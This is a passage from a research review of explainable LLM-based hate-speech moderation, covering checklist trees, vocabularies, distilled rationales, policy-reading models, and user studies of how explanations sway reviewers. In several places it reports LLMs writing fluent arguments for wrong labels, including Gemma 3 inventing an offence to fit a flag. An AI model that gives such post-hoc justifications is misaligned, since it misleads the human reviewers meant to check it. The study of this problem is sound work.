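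### How much of the verdict the path explains

The path through the tree accurately shows how the last step turns the ten answers into a verdict, so no language model has to describe it. Because the tree is a fixed set of rules, anyone who has the ten answers can retrace the verdict, change one answer and see whether the result changes.

The path does not explain how the LLM reached each answer. If the LLM answered "Yes" to the slur question whenever a comment mentioned women near a swear word, it could still write that "ain't shit" is an epithet, and the tree would pass the answer on with no sign of the problem. Masking the phrase and asking again, as in HateXScore's quotation test, could expose this.

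Even without such a test, the checklist gives a moderator more to check than MoMoE's votes do. A moderator can verify "There is no threat" by reading the post, but can't verify "the civility expert voted to remove it" that way. In one of the printed examples, a comment wishes sexual violence on one person, and the LLM wrongly answered "Yes" to the threats question, which asks about harm to a group. A reviewer who saw the answer could correct it.

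The trained trees also depart from the definitions behind them, which require a protected target. Question 1 has little influence on the trees, while dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement matter most. The researchers suggest that question 1 is redundant because a dehumanising post nearly always has a target. This is plausible, but the threats question refers only to "some group", so a tree that skips question 1 could classify a threat against a football club's supporters as hate speech.

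Another of the researchers' examples is a post containing a form of a racial slur that is common among Black Americans. The checklist classified the post as hateful, but the dataset's annotators had labeled it harmless, and the researchers think the label is wrong. They may be right, but the annotators may have read the word as everyday speech within the group, and none of the checklist's ten questions covers who is speaking.

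### Results within and across datasets

xList-Hate measures performance by AUC, the chance that a system scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across eight language models and five datasets, the checklist beat a direct question about hate speech in 37 of 40 comparisons, even though its tree had trained on other datasets. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the checklist raised AUC on HateXplain from 0.625 to 0.802.

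Fine-tuning the same models on labelled posts is a harder test. The next table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model. Each row names the training data, and the "elsewhere" columns average the scores on four other datasets.

| Training data | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, elsewhere | Fine-tuned, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
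| HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

Across all eight models and three training sets, fine-tuning always did at least as well as the checklist on the dataset used for training, and it did better on other datasets in 16 of 24 cases. The researchers' claim that the checklist is more robust rests mainly on a relative measure, the score on other datasets divided by the score on the training dataset, which can favor a system that starts with a lower score. With Measuring Hate Speech as training data, Gemma's checklist kept 104% of its score on other datasets and the fine-tuned version kept 99%, but the fine-tuned version was more accurate on both the training dataset and the others.

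The checklist takes a lot of computing to run. Gemma took 2.7 seconds per post to answer the ten questions on one graphics card, so a platform with 100 million posts a day would need about 3,100 of these cards running without a break. Changing the policy takes far less computing, because the platform can keep the stored answers and train a new tree almost at once.

### Whether splitting the question helps

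The checklist's large lead over the direct question does not show that splitting the question helped, because the checklist also had worked examples and a tree trained on labelled posts, which the direct question lacked. HateDecide, an evaluation Paschalides and colleagues published in autumn 2026, better isolated the effect of splitting. It gave each model the same definition and list of component questions in both conditions. In one condition the model gave a verdict, and in the other it answered two or three component questions and a fixed rule combined the answers. For HateXplain, the rule counted a post as hateful only if it targeted a social group and expressed hatred or contempt for its members.

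Splitting significantly improved macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts) in 6 of 30 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 11. The other 13 were inconclusive. Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor GPT-6 Sol gained significantly on any dataset.

The biggest gain was for a model that started out very weak, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that had called almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech hateful. Splitting the question raised its macro-F1 from 0.220 to 0.578. It cleared 1,255 harmless comments, and in 96% of those cases the model detected abuse but classed it as not aimed at anyone's identity. Splitting hurt a small model called Decider. On HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases, Decider caught 76% of the hateful sentences when asked directly but only 17% after splitting, because a single wrong "No" was enough to clear a hateful sentence.

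Keeping the direct question and using 200 labelled posts to choose a better threshold is simpler, and it often worked as well as splitting the question. Across three models and three datasets, splitting did significantly better than the tuned threshold in one of the nine cases and significantly worse in three.

These results weaken the case that the checklist improves accuracy, but do not refute it. Unlike a fixed rule that requires every answer to be "Yes", a learned tree can ignore a question that the LLM answers badly, so training the tree may account for much of the checklist's success.

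In HateDecide, all six configurations of decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers, were good at naming the group that a sentence mentioned, with macro-F1 above 0.92. None exceeded 0.54 at telling apart kinds of abuse such as insults, dehumanisation and threats. The second test was harder, with six options and several rare ones, which partly explains the gap. The low scores are still a concern for the checklist, because its trees rely most on dehumanisation and threats. An explanation is likely to be right that a post is about Muslims, but its claim that the post dehumanises them needs checking.

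### Vocabularies as evidence

*Explain the Flag* takes part of its evidence from outside the language model. The researchers collected words that Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, marks with labels such as "derogatory", and removed those that do not demean a particular group. This left 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the word's offensive and harmless meanings and names the characteristic it targets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the descriptions. Two legal specialists reviewed every Greek entry but only a tenth of the English and French ones, and found more than 90% satisfactory.

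A post goes through two checks. In the first, software reduces its words to their dictionary forms and looks for matches in the vocabulary. An LLM then reads the post alongside the matching entry and decides whether the word is offensive in that context. The Greek word "αδελφή", for example, can mean "sister" or "nun", but it is also a slur for a gay man. In the second check, an LLM works without the vocabulary and looks for attacks on people because of who they are, using a list of twelve characteristics that includes occupation and political affiliation. The instructions for question 1 of the Madrid checklist explicitly exclude both, so the two systems would treat an insult to all bankers or all socialists differently.

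The system flags a post if either check does. If both do, another LLM merges their findings into one explanation.

Only the vocabulary match gives this explanation a firm basis, because it is recorded and a reader can look up the entry. We don't know whether the entry determined the LLM's judgement of the word in context. The check without a vocabulary is an ordinary LLM verdict with a reason attached. When both checks flag a post, the LLM that merges them writes its explanation after the verdict, much as GPT-4o does when it condenses MoMoE's votes.

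To test the system, the researchers selected 1,600 tweets (600 in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek). The 18 volunteer annotators were members or collaborators of organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights or online safety. Three of them judged each tweet, and the majority view counted as the correct label. The LLM-only baseline used only the second check. The table gives F1 scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and smaller Llama models.

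| Language | Model | LLM only | With vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| English | Llama family | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| French | Claude | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French | Llama family | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Greek | Claude | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Greek | Llama family | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The vocabulary helped in five of the six cases. Because the system accepts a flag from either check, adding the vocabulary can only add flags, both right and wrong. This worked very well for Claude in English, where the share of hateful tweets it caught rose from 76% to 89% while precision fell only from 93% to 92%. In Greek, however, one in four of Claude's flags was wrong.

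About half of the test tweets were hateful. If only 1% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about 10% of the English system's flags would be correct. Ordinary harmless posts are probably easier to recognise than the harmless tweets in the test, so the real figure may be higher.

The annotators also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation showed why a tweet was hate speech. Claude averaged 4.24 in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek, and the Llama models scored slightly lower in each language. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and wordiness, and some annotators also said that explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. The researchers link the low Greek scores to wrong flags, which the LLM had to justify without support from the tweet. An explanation could be fluent even when the flag was wrong.

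The researchers report that their system outperforms LLM-only baselines, but they compared them only on detection. Annotators rated explanations from two versions of the full system and none from the LLM-only baseline. The vocabulary may well improve explanations, but the study did not test this. It also did not include people whose own posts the system had flagged.

### Training small models on written reasons

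Several groups have trained smaller models on a large model's reasons, a method called distillation, to avoid the cost of running the large model on every post. In an early example, *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to explain step by step whether posts were offensive, then trained small models on the explanations that led to the correct label. Generating the explanations cost $40 for each version of the method.

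A Flan-T5 model trained only on labels reached 81.7% accuracy on SBIC, the collection of posts behind SBIC-Explain. Short human notes on the target and the implied stereotype raised this to 83.5%, and GPT-3.5's explanations raised it to 85.2%. The gain was larger on HateXplain, which the model had not trained on, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to as much as 71.6%.

However, the trained model still writes its label first and its reason second. The explanations improved its training, but the reason it gives for a particular post cannot affect the verdict. GPT-4, not people, graded the quality of its explanations, using 50 posts that every model in the comparison had classified correctly.

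*TARGE* (Hashir and Kim, 2025) feeds the reasons into the classifier. Mistral-7B picks out telling words and reasons, one small model encodes them, another encodes the post, and a final layer combines the two. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 91.3% on posts from Gab and from 52.3% to 62.8% on posts from Twitter. On ETHOS, a set of 998 comments, it rose from 80.4% to 87.1%, but the test set is an eighth of those, about 125 comments, so the gain is about eight more correct answers.

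For the HateXplain posts, which include those from Gab and Twitter, software compared Mistral's reasons with the words that human annotators had marked, and prompted Mistral again until the two were similar enough. A platform can't do this for a new post, because no annotator has marked it. If the researchers also applied this step to test posts, the scores are too high.

The evidence of faithfulness is also weaker than the scores suggest. Comprehensiveness was 0.74 and sufficiency 0.001, which are excellent, but both were measured on words that a separate technique marked after the post had been classified. They therefore do not show that the classifier used Mistral's reasons. Because the classifier also receives the whole post, it could work largely without relying on those reasons.

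In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) also put the reason before the label, and focused on training with little data. They took 256 posts for each label and had a language model explain the correct label, then argue for each wrong one. Further training taught the model to prefer the explanation of the correct label. On HateXplain's three categories, this raised the macro-F1 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.58 to 0.64. GPT-5-chat scored 0.62 with 16 examples in its prompt. The same Llama model scored 0.72 when trained on the whole dataset to give labels without explanations. On a dataset of veiled hate speech, training on the small set with explanations did better, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.62 for the full set without them.

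GPT-4o-mini rated more than 96% of the explanations as agreeing with the label that followed. This standard is easy to meet, because an argument for a wrong label would also agree with its label. The training method itself depends on a language model's ability to write usable arguments for wrong labels on request.

### A written policy behind a fast filter

When a model learns a policy through training, a platform that changes its rules has to train the model again. The two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which anyone can download, instead read the platform's written policy each time they judge a post. OpenAI trained them to reason from that policy before labeling the content. Users can see the full reasoning and choose how much of it the model does. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces a set of ready-made written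 policies for protecting teenagers.

This design gives reasons before the verdict and has few fixed parts. A moderator can read how the model applied each rule, but has no tree or vocabulary match to check that explanation against. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks. The article recommends the new models for emerging risks, changing policies and cases where an explanation matters more than speed. They therefore fit best behind a fast filter that settles the easy posts and passes on the doubtful ones.

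A platform should test such a policy before relying on it, because the definitions supplied in HateDecide did not reliably improve agreement with the human labels. Even CoPE, a model trained to follow policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition. The GPT models in that evaluation had reasoning switched off, so a model with reasoning on might do better.

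Paschalides and colleagues also simulated using Laya, the small model on their own server, as a fast filter. Laya classified every post and passed the 20% for which its confidence was lowest to GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 rose on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Laya alone | Laya, with 20% to Sol | Jev alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, texts written to fool classifiers | 0.658 | 0.729 | 0.826 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.691 |
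| HateXplain | 0.730 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

The choice of second model matters. When Laya passed the same posts to GPT-5.6 Luna, the HateXplain score fell to 0.714.

At the prices recorded in the study, sending a fifth of posts to Sol would cost about $0.24 per 1,000 posts, roughly seven times the price of using Jev for all of them. Jev was far better than the combination on Dynamic and about three points worse on the other two datasets. It came within 1.6 points of Sol on HateCheck but was seven points behind on Dynamic. Splitting the question would raise Jev's price to $0.054 on HateCheck, still about 95% below Sol's. A platform could afford to record component answers for every post this way, and reviewers could inspect them, but the verdicts might not be better.

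## The GPT-3 experiment on explanations that mislead

A written reason is useful to a reviewer only if it helps them decide correctly. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of this, in which 2,400 people in the United States rated tweets with and without explanations by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Current models write far better, so the size of the effects may have changed. The experiment is still relevant to systems that classify first and explain afterwards, because the researchers told GPT-3 which label to defend, whether or not it was right.

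### A hundred tweets and a label to defend

The tweets came from HateXplain, where three workers had labelled each post. The researchers left out posts labelled offensive and grouped the rest by how many workers had called them hateful. They then drew 25 tweets at random from each of the four groups (none, one, two or all three), so the workers had disagreed on half of the 100 tweets.

The researchers gave GPT-3 several prompts for each tweet. In the direct prompt, they asked it to explain why the tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was non-hateful. In a second version, they added "Let's think step-by-step" to get a longer argument. In a third, they asked only for the tweet's context and mentioned no label. Every prompt contained four sample explanations, chosen partly because they were persuasive.

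The survey had three rounds with different people in each. People in the first round saw only the tweet. Those in the second also saw one explanation, and those in the third saw either both explanations side by side or the context. This made eight versions of each tweet, and three people rated each version. Each of the 2,400 participants rated a single tweet, scoring its hatefulness from 1 to 5. Anyone who had seen an explanation also scored the explanation's quality.

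### How far the ratings moved

The table gives the average hatefulness scores. The last column is the score for hateful tweets minus the score for non-hateful ones, so a larger gap means that readers told the two apart better.

| What readers saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| "Hateful" explanation | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| "Non-hateful" explanation | 2.73 | 3.57 | 0.84 |
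| Both explanations | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| "Hateful", step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| "Non-hateful", step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 | 1.12 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
| Context | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

The direct "hateful" explanation misled readers the most. It raised the score of non-hateful tweets by 0.48 but left the score of hateful tweets unchanged, probably because readers already considered those hateful. This shrank the gap between the two scores by more than half. The direct "non-hateful" explanation lowered both scores by about 0.4. If every explanation had supported the wrong label, non-hateful tweets would have scored higher than hateful ones, at 3.64 versus 3.57.

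The step-by-step version gave different results. Its arguments that a tweet was hateful raised the scores of hateful tweets by 0.43 but those of non-hateful tweets by only 0.09. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to construct convoluted arguments for a wrong label and that readers found them unsound. Research on misinformation gives this idea some support. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that logically invalid explanations were less credible and therefore deceived people less. But the idea doesn't fit the GPT-3 ratings very well. For non-hateful tweets, readers rated the soundness of the step-by-step "hateful" arguments at 3.47 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.49 for the direct ones.

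The context prompt produced the widest gap, even though readers rated its texts lowest for quality and many of the texts only summarised the tweet. This may be due to chance, since the researchers did not test whether the gaps differ. They also report a change of 0.24 for non-hateful tweets, but their averages differ by 0.34.

For non-hateful tweets, readers found the direct "hateful" explanation more persuasive (3.37) than the direct "non-hateful" one (3.03), even though the "non-hateful" one was correct. Wang and colleagues point out that many tweets in the dataset contain slurs but are harmless in context, which makes the harmless reading harder to argue.

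### How the researchers arrived at 20%

The paper's best-known finding is that GPT-3's explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. To calculate this figure, the researchers counted scores of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and scores of 4 or 5 as "hateful", and took the majority of the three ratings as the verdict. They counted a tweet as "misclassified" if the verdict after an explanation differed from the verdict in the first round. A tweet would therefore count as misclassified even if the first three readers had been wrong and an explanation led the next three to the right answer.

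One non-hateful tweet begins "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". Three people who saw no explanation scored it 2, 2 and 4, so the majority verdict was non-hateful. GPT-3's direct "hateful" explanation said that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology". The three people who read this explanation scored the tweet 4, 1 and 4, which changed the verdict to hateful. Yet they gave the explanation only 2.0 for persuasiveness. The verdict changed because one more person chose 4, and that person might have chosen 4 without the explanation.

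Changes like this would happen without any explanations. Suppose a share *p* of all readers would call a tweet hateful, and ignore scores of 3. The probability that a majority of three readers calls it hateful is

*m* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³,

and the probability that two separate groups of three reach different verdicts is 2*m*(1 − *m*). For a tweet that 80% of readers consider hateful, *m* is 0.896 and the two groups disagree 19% of the time. For a tweet that divides readers two to one, they disagree 38% of the time.

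*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that annotators who answered the same question twice were inconsistent around 25% of the time across four language tasks. In an earlier experiment on hate speech (Abercrombie et al., 2023), annotators agreed with their own earlier answers significantly less than annotation projects usually assume.

Wang and colleagues had no second group that rated the tweets without explanations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 20% is due to GPT-3 and how much to this background variation. The average scores are better evidence. Random variation would push scores up about as often as down, but with direct explanations the averages mostly moved in the direction the explanations supported, by amounts too large to put down to chance.

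### Showing both sides

When readers saw both direct explanations, non-hateful tweets averaged 3.14 and hateful ones 3.97, almost exactly their scores with no explanation. The two-sided explanation removed the bias of the one-sided ones, but it did not make readers noticeably better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. A platform that used it would mainly be preventing its own explanations from biasing readers.

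Wang and colleagues were surprised that many verdicts still changed after the direct two-sided explanation. Chance would easily explain this, since verdicts based on three people can change in both directions without changing the average. The step-by-step two-sided explanation changed fewer verdicts, and the researchers considered it more promising.

It was also long, averaging 173 words, compared with 75 for the direct two-sided version and 28 for the context. On a phone, some of these texts did not fit on one screen. The survey software recorded that 69 of the 300 readers did not scroll. They may have read only the argument that the tweet was hateful, which came first. When the researchers excluded those 69 people, the number of changed verdicts fell further. This could mean that reading both sides helps, or that people who scroll are more careful. The exclusions also left some tweets with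 fewer than three ratings.

Moderators with a queue of posts to get through have good reason to skim, so a platform that wants to show explanations for both sides would do better to keep them short and vary which comes first.

### What happens when the flag is wrong

An explainer told to "explain why this post is hateful" does what GPT-3 did under the direct "hateful" prompt. If the classifier is right, the explanation may do little harm. If the classifier has flagged the harmless woman-on-the-bus post, the reviewer who is supposed to catch the mistake reads a fluent argument for it, which is the condition that raised scores by 0.48.

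Newer models can also invent an offence to fit a label, as Gemma 3 did with the joke about the painted computer. Unlike the readers in the GPT-3 experiment, a reviewer also sees the flag and may give it extra weight.

Moderators may not be swayed as easily as the people in the experiment, who had no training and only a one-sentence definition of hate speech. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people labelling ambiguous material with an LLM's help drifted towards its suggestions, and cautions that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) provides some evidence of resistance. Its annotators labelled hateful posts that combine text and images, usually with a model's labels and explanations as hints. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 on 500 new posts without them. If the hints had pulled everyone towards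 the same answer, the difference should have been larger. However, this test measured only agreement between annotators, so it could have missed a shared mistake.

The original annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets, so even the "correct" labels are open to dispute. Readers who had seen no explanation rated the non-hateful tweets slightly above the middle of the scale. People may be harder to mislead about an obviously harmless post, but the posts a classifier wrongly flags probably include many borderline ones.

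### False trust in answers to science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined a similar problem in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using newer models and questions with definite answers. They showed each of 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 each time they were right.

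Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3. The fifth read a two-sided explanation from V3, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
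|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of the answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would have a false-trust rate of 50%.

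The results for one-sided explanations resemble those of the GPT-3 experiment. People who read a one-sided explanation accepted more right answers, and also slightly more wrong ones, than people who saw only the answer. Only the two-sided explanation clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, and it also increased acceptance of right ones.

In the paper's summary, the researchers overstate these results. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with showing no explanation, but the answer-only group had the highest false-trust rate of all. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but every kind of explanation still did better than none on false trust, the paper's main measure. They also write in the summary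 that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Full reasoning traces reached the same accuracy, 60.4%, because people who saw them accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones.

All these differences are small for a study of this size. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point lead of two-sided explanations over bare answers comes to about 13 judgements. The margin of error on that lead is roughly 10 points either way, even before accounting for each person making eight of the judgements.

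Two findings from the study's smaller breakdowns are worth testing on moderators. When participants said they might be able to solve a problem given time, the two-sided explanation was associated with much higher accuracy than the answer alone (64.0% against 47.4%). When they said they already knew the answer, it was associated with lower accuracy (61.5% against 80.0%). If that pattern holds, arguments on both sides could help reviewers who are unsure but distract those who are sure.

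Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided explanations did best, with 83.0% of responses positive, although the model that wrote them had not produced the answer. R1's own reasoning trace scored 56.5%, though a trace may not faithfully record how a model decides either. In classify-then-explain moderation, readers are also expected to rely on explanations from a model that had no part in the decision.

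The study supports the concern that people who can't check a moderation verdict themselves may judge it by how good the explanation sounds. Its numbers should not be applied to hate speech. An integral has one value, but people who disagree about a post may be defining hate speech differently. Moderators can also read the post and form an opinion, while most participants could not solve the problems. The arguments against correct science answers also tended to be empty. For one integral, V3 listed mistakes someone could make in the calculation, but R1 had made none of them. An argument against a hate speech flag can have more substance, for instance that the poster was quoting someone else.

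### Reporting illegal posts with an AI assistant

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment that applies two-sided explanations to moderation. It studied people who report illegal posts, which EU law requires platforms to let them do. The 450 participants lived in Germany and used a copy of a social media site with 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law. They had to choose the provision that each illegal post broke. The cases covered incitement to hatred, banned symbols, public calls to commit crimes and drug sales.

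One group worked without the assistant. For the second group, the assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The third group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. The researchers had planted an error, so in both assisted groups the assistant was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

| Assistant | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
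|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 46.0% correct | 74.0% correct |
| Right | 86.7% correct | 82.0% correct |

When the assistant was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision far more often than those who saw a single suggestion. When it was right, they did so less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If we take both differences at face value, showing both sides gives better results overall when the assistant is wrong more than about 14% of the time. When the assistant was right, the median decision took 3 minutes 56 seconds with arguments on both sides, compared with 3 minutes 24 seconds with a single suggestion.

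The advantage was largest when the wrong suggestion was close to the right one, such as the law against public calls to commit crimes instead of the law against incitement to hatred. It was much smaller when the suggestion was irrelevant, since people could see that for themselves. This is encouraging because moderators with a reasonably good classifier face the first kind of error more often.

The experiment can't show that the arguments made the difference, because the two designs also differed in whether the software highlighted an answer. People may have just accepted the highlighted answer. A version with a single reason and no highlighted answer would separate the two effects.

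The experiment also doesn't test the error that worried Wang and colleagues. Both posts that counted were illegal, so participants were choosing which law each post broke, not whether it broke one. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded people who had reported any of the ten harmless posts. When the assistant suggested a law that was too broad, 91.7% of people in the two-sided group chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 81.5% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that two-sided arguments made people more lenient.

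### More trust without better decisions

Outside moderation, several experiments have found that LLM explanations change how much people rely on a system without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people saw GPT-4o's predictions of whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants were about equally accurate in all four conditions, but those who read an explanation tended to follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

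The neutral explanation increased reliance most clearly, and the effect weakened when the language became extreme. A platform therefore can't solve the problem by instructing its explainer to avoid persuasive language. Replacing the human reviewer with another model may not solve it either. According to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary plausible explanations shifted AI judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion.

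A survey that measures only trust would not show whether explanations mislead people. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explain AI decisions, with and without an LLM's written commentary. The commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts benefited most. These ratings do not measure how well people judged the AI.

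The evidence on misinformation is more favourable. Two online experiments in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that explanations generally helped people recognise false claims, although the effect depended on whether an explanation based on a post's content agreed with one based on its social context. *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations helped people decide faster without causing over-reliance. People can often check a false claim against outside facts, which may make bad explanations easier to spot for misinformation than for hate speech.

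Explanations can also reduce trust when readers know the subject and the explanations are poor. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained its verdicts on abusive language. More than half expected such explanations to be highly useful. The participants then looked at examples drawn from a set of 70 texts, with explanations by four models, and answered again. Their average rating fell by 48% for usefulness and by 64% for trustworthiness.

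All four models were small and are now old, the largest being the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The survey also had no comparison group, so the size of the fall has little bearing on current systems. The complaints are more informative. Four of the 15 named logical errors as the most common fault, three named vagueness and two named cultural bias, such as stereotypes about the group under attack. The models handled sarcasm and self-deprecating humour especially badly.

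Di Bonaventura and colleagues also asked the 15 participants, who knew how language models work, what a good explanation would look like. Eleven wanted one that made sense in terms of human reasoning, and only three wanted one that reflected the model's reasoning. One participant wanted an explanation to "guide my own reasoning". This is a sensible request if the verdict is right, but if it is wrong, an explanation that fits human reasoning well makes the error harder to notice.

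## Snapchat's moderators and the explanations that speed up review

Professional moderators know their platform's rules, so they may have little use for an explanation of why a post breaks one. They also have long queues, and their employer might value explanations mostly for the time they save. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) measured how much time explanations saved 25 Snapchat moderators. None was a new hire and all had reviewed abusive posts before, although most usually dealt with posts that combine text with other media.

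### One post in three settings

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. The table shows how the post "Immigrants are parasites" would look in each. Snapchat's internal rules are confidential, so the rule shown paraphrases a public one from Meta that the researchers use as an example.

| Setting | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|
| Post alone | "Immigrants are parasites" |
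| Post with the rule | The same post, and a notice that the policy bans dehumanising people for a protected characteristic, for instance by comparing them to insects |
| Post with marked spans | The same post, with "Immigrants" marked as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison |

The rule is a generic explanation because the same text fits any post that breaks it. The marked spans are a structured explanation, specific to this post. No moderator saw the same post twice, and the researchers varied the order of the settings. They told the moderators that the software was timing them and asked them to judge the post, not the explanation.

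### The time saved

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Marked spans cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which would let a moderator review about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. Quoting the rule changed the time by only 0.02 seconds, which could easily be due to chance (p = .94).

The moderators worked at very different speeds. With the post alone, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. To allow for this, Calabrese and colleagues fitted the model

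time = *a*ₘ + *b* × length + *c* × setting,

where *a*ₘ is the usual speed of moderator *m*, *length* is the length of the post, *setting* is 1 if there was an explanation and 0 if not, and *c* is the explanation's effect. For marked spans, *c* was −1.34 seconds with a standard error of 0.32, so the plausible range for the saving is about 0.7 to 2 seconds. But the model assumes that explanations affect everyone equally, and the individual results suggest otherwise. The range for moderators in general is therefore probably wider.

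| Change from post alone | With the rule | With marked spans |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly faster | 5 moderators (20%) | 9 moderators (36%) |
| No significant change | 13 (52%) | 13 (52%) |
| Significantly slower | 7 (28%) | 3 (12%) |

Some of these individual changes came from practice. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work in slang, abbreviations or topic, and the researchers think everyone needed time to adjust during the first 800 posts. All three moderators who slowed down with marked spans had started with them, and one of the three reported ignoring the explanations. Of the nine who started with marked spans, two got faster, compared with seven of the 16 who saw them later.

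Practice should have much less effect on the average time saved, because each setting came first about equally often. Marked spans came first one more time than the other settings, which if anything would make them look slower. The counts of faster and slower moderators are less reliable, because a moderator who began with the post alone would probably have sped up with practice anyway.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the marked spans, 8% preferred the rule and 8% had no preference. Only 8% used the rule consistently, while 80% looked at it when in doubt and 12% ignored it. By comparison, 60% used the marked spans consistently, 32% when in doubt and 8% not at all. The low use of the rule may explain why it made no difference, since people who already know a policy well have little reason to reread it 800 times.

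### Why the explanations came from people

The explanations in this experiment came from PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) introduced in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*. No model wrote them. Crowdworkers marked the spans, and an expert reviewed half of the annotations and approved more than 90% of those. The posts are difficult because people originally wrote them to fool a classifier.

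PLEAD also has a fixed procedure for turning marked spans into a verdict. A post is hateful if it contains everything that one of the policy's rules requires, such as a target, a protected characteristic and a threat, unless the post's author rejects the message. "Artists are parasites" is not hate speech under this policy, because a profession is not a protected characteristic. A model that marked the spans and then applied this procedure would find its reasons before reaching a verdict, and its explanation would accurately describe the last step of the decision. The Snapchat experiment had no such model, so it can show whether explanations help moderators but not whether they accurately describe how a model made its decision.

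The researchers used human explanations because the best model available had an F1 of only 52.96%. This score is calculated by splitting each explanation into small parts, such as "the target is 'immigrants'", and measuring how many match the human version. Only 14% of the model's explanations matched completely. People did not always agree either. On harmless posts, one crowdworker's marks scored about 62% when compared with the others', and 22% matched completely.

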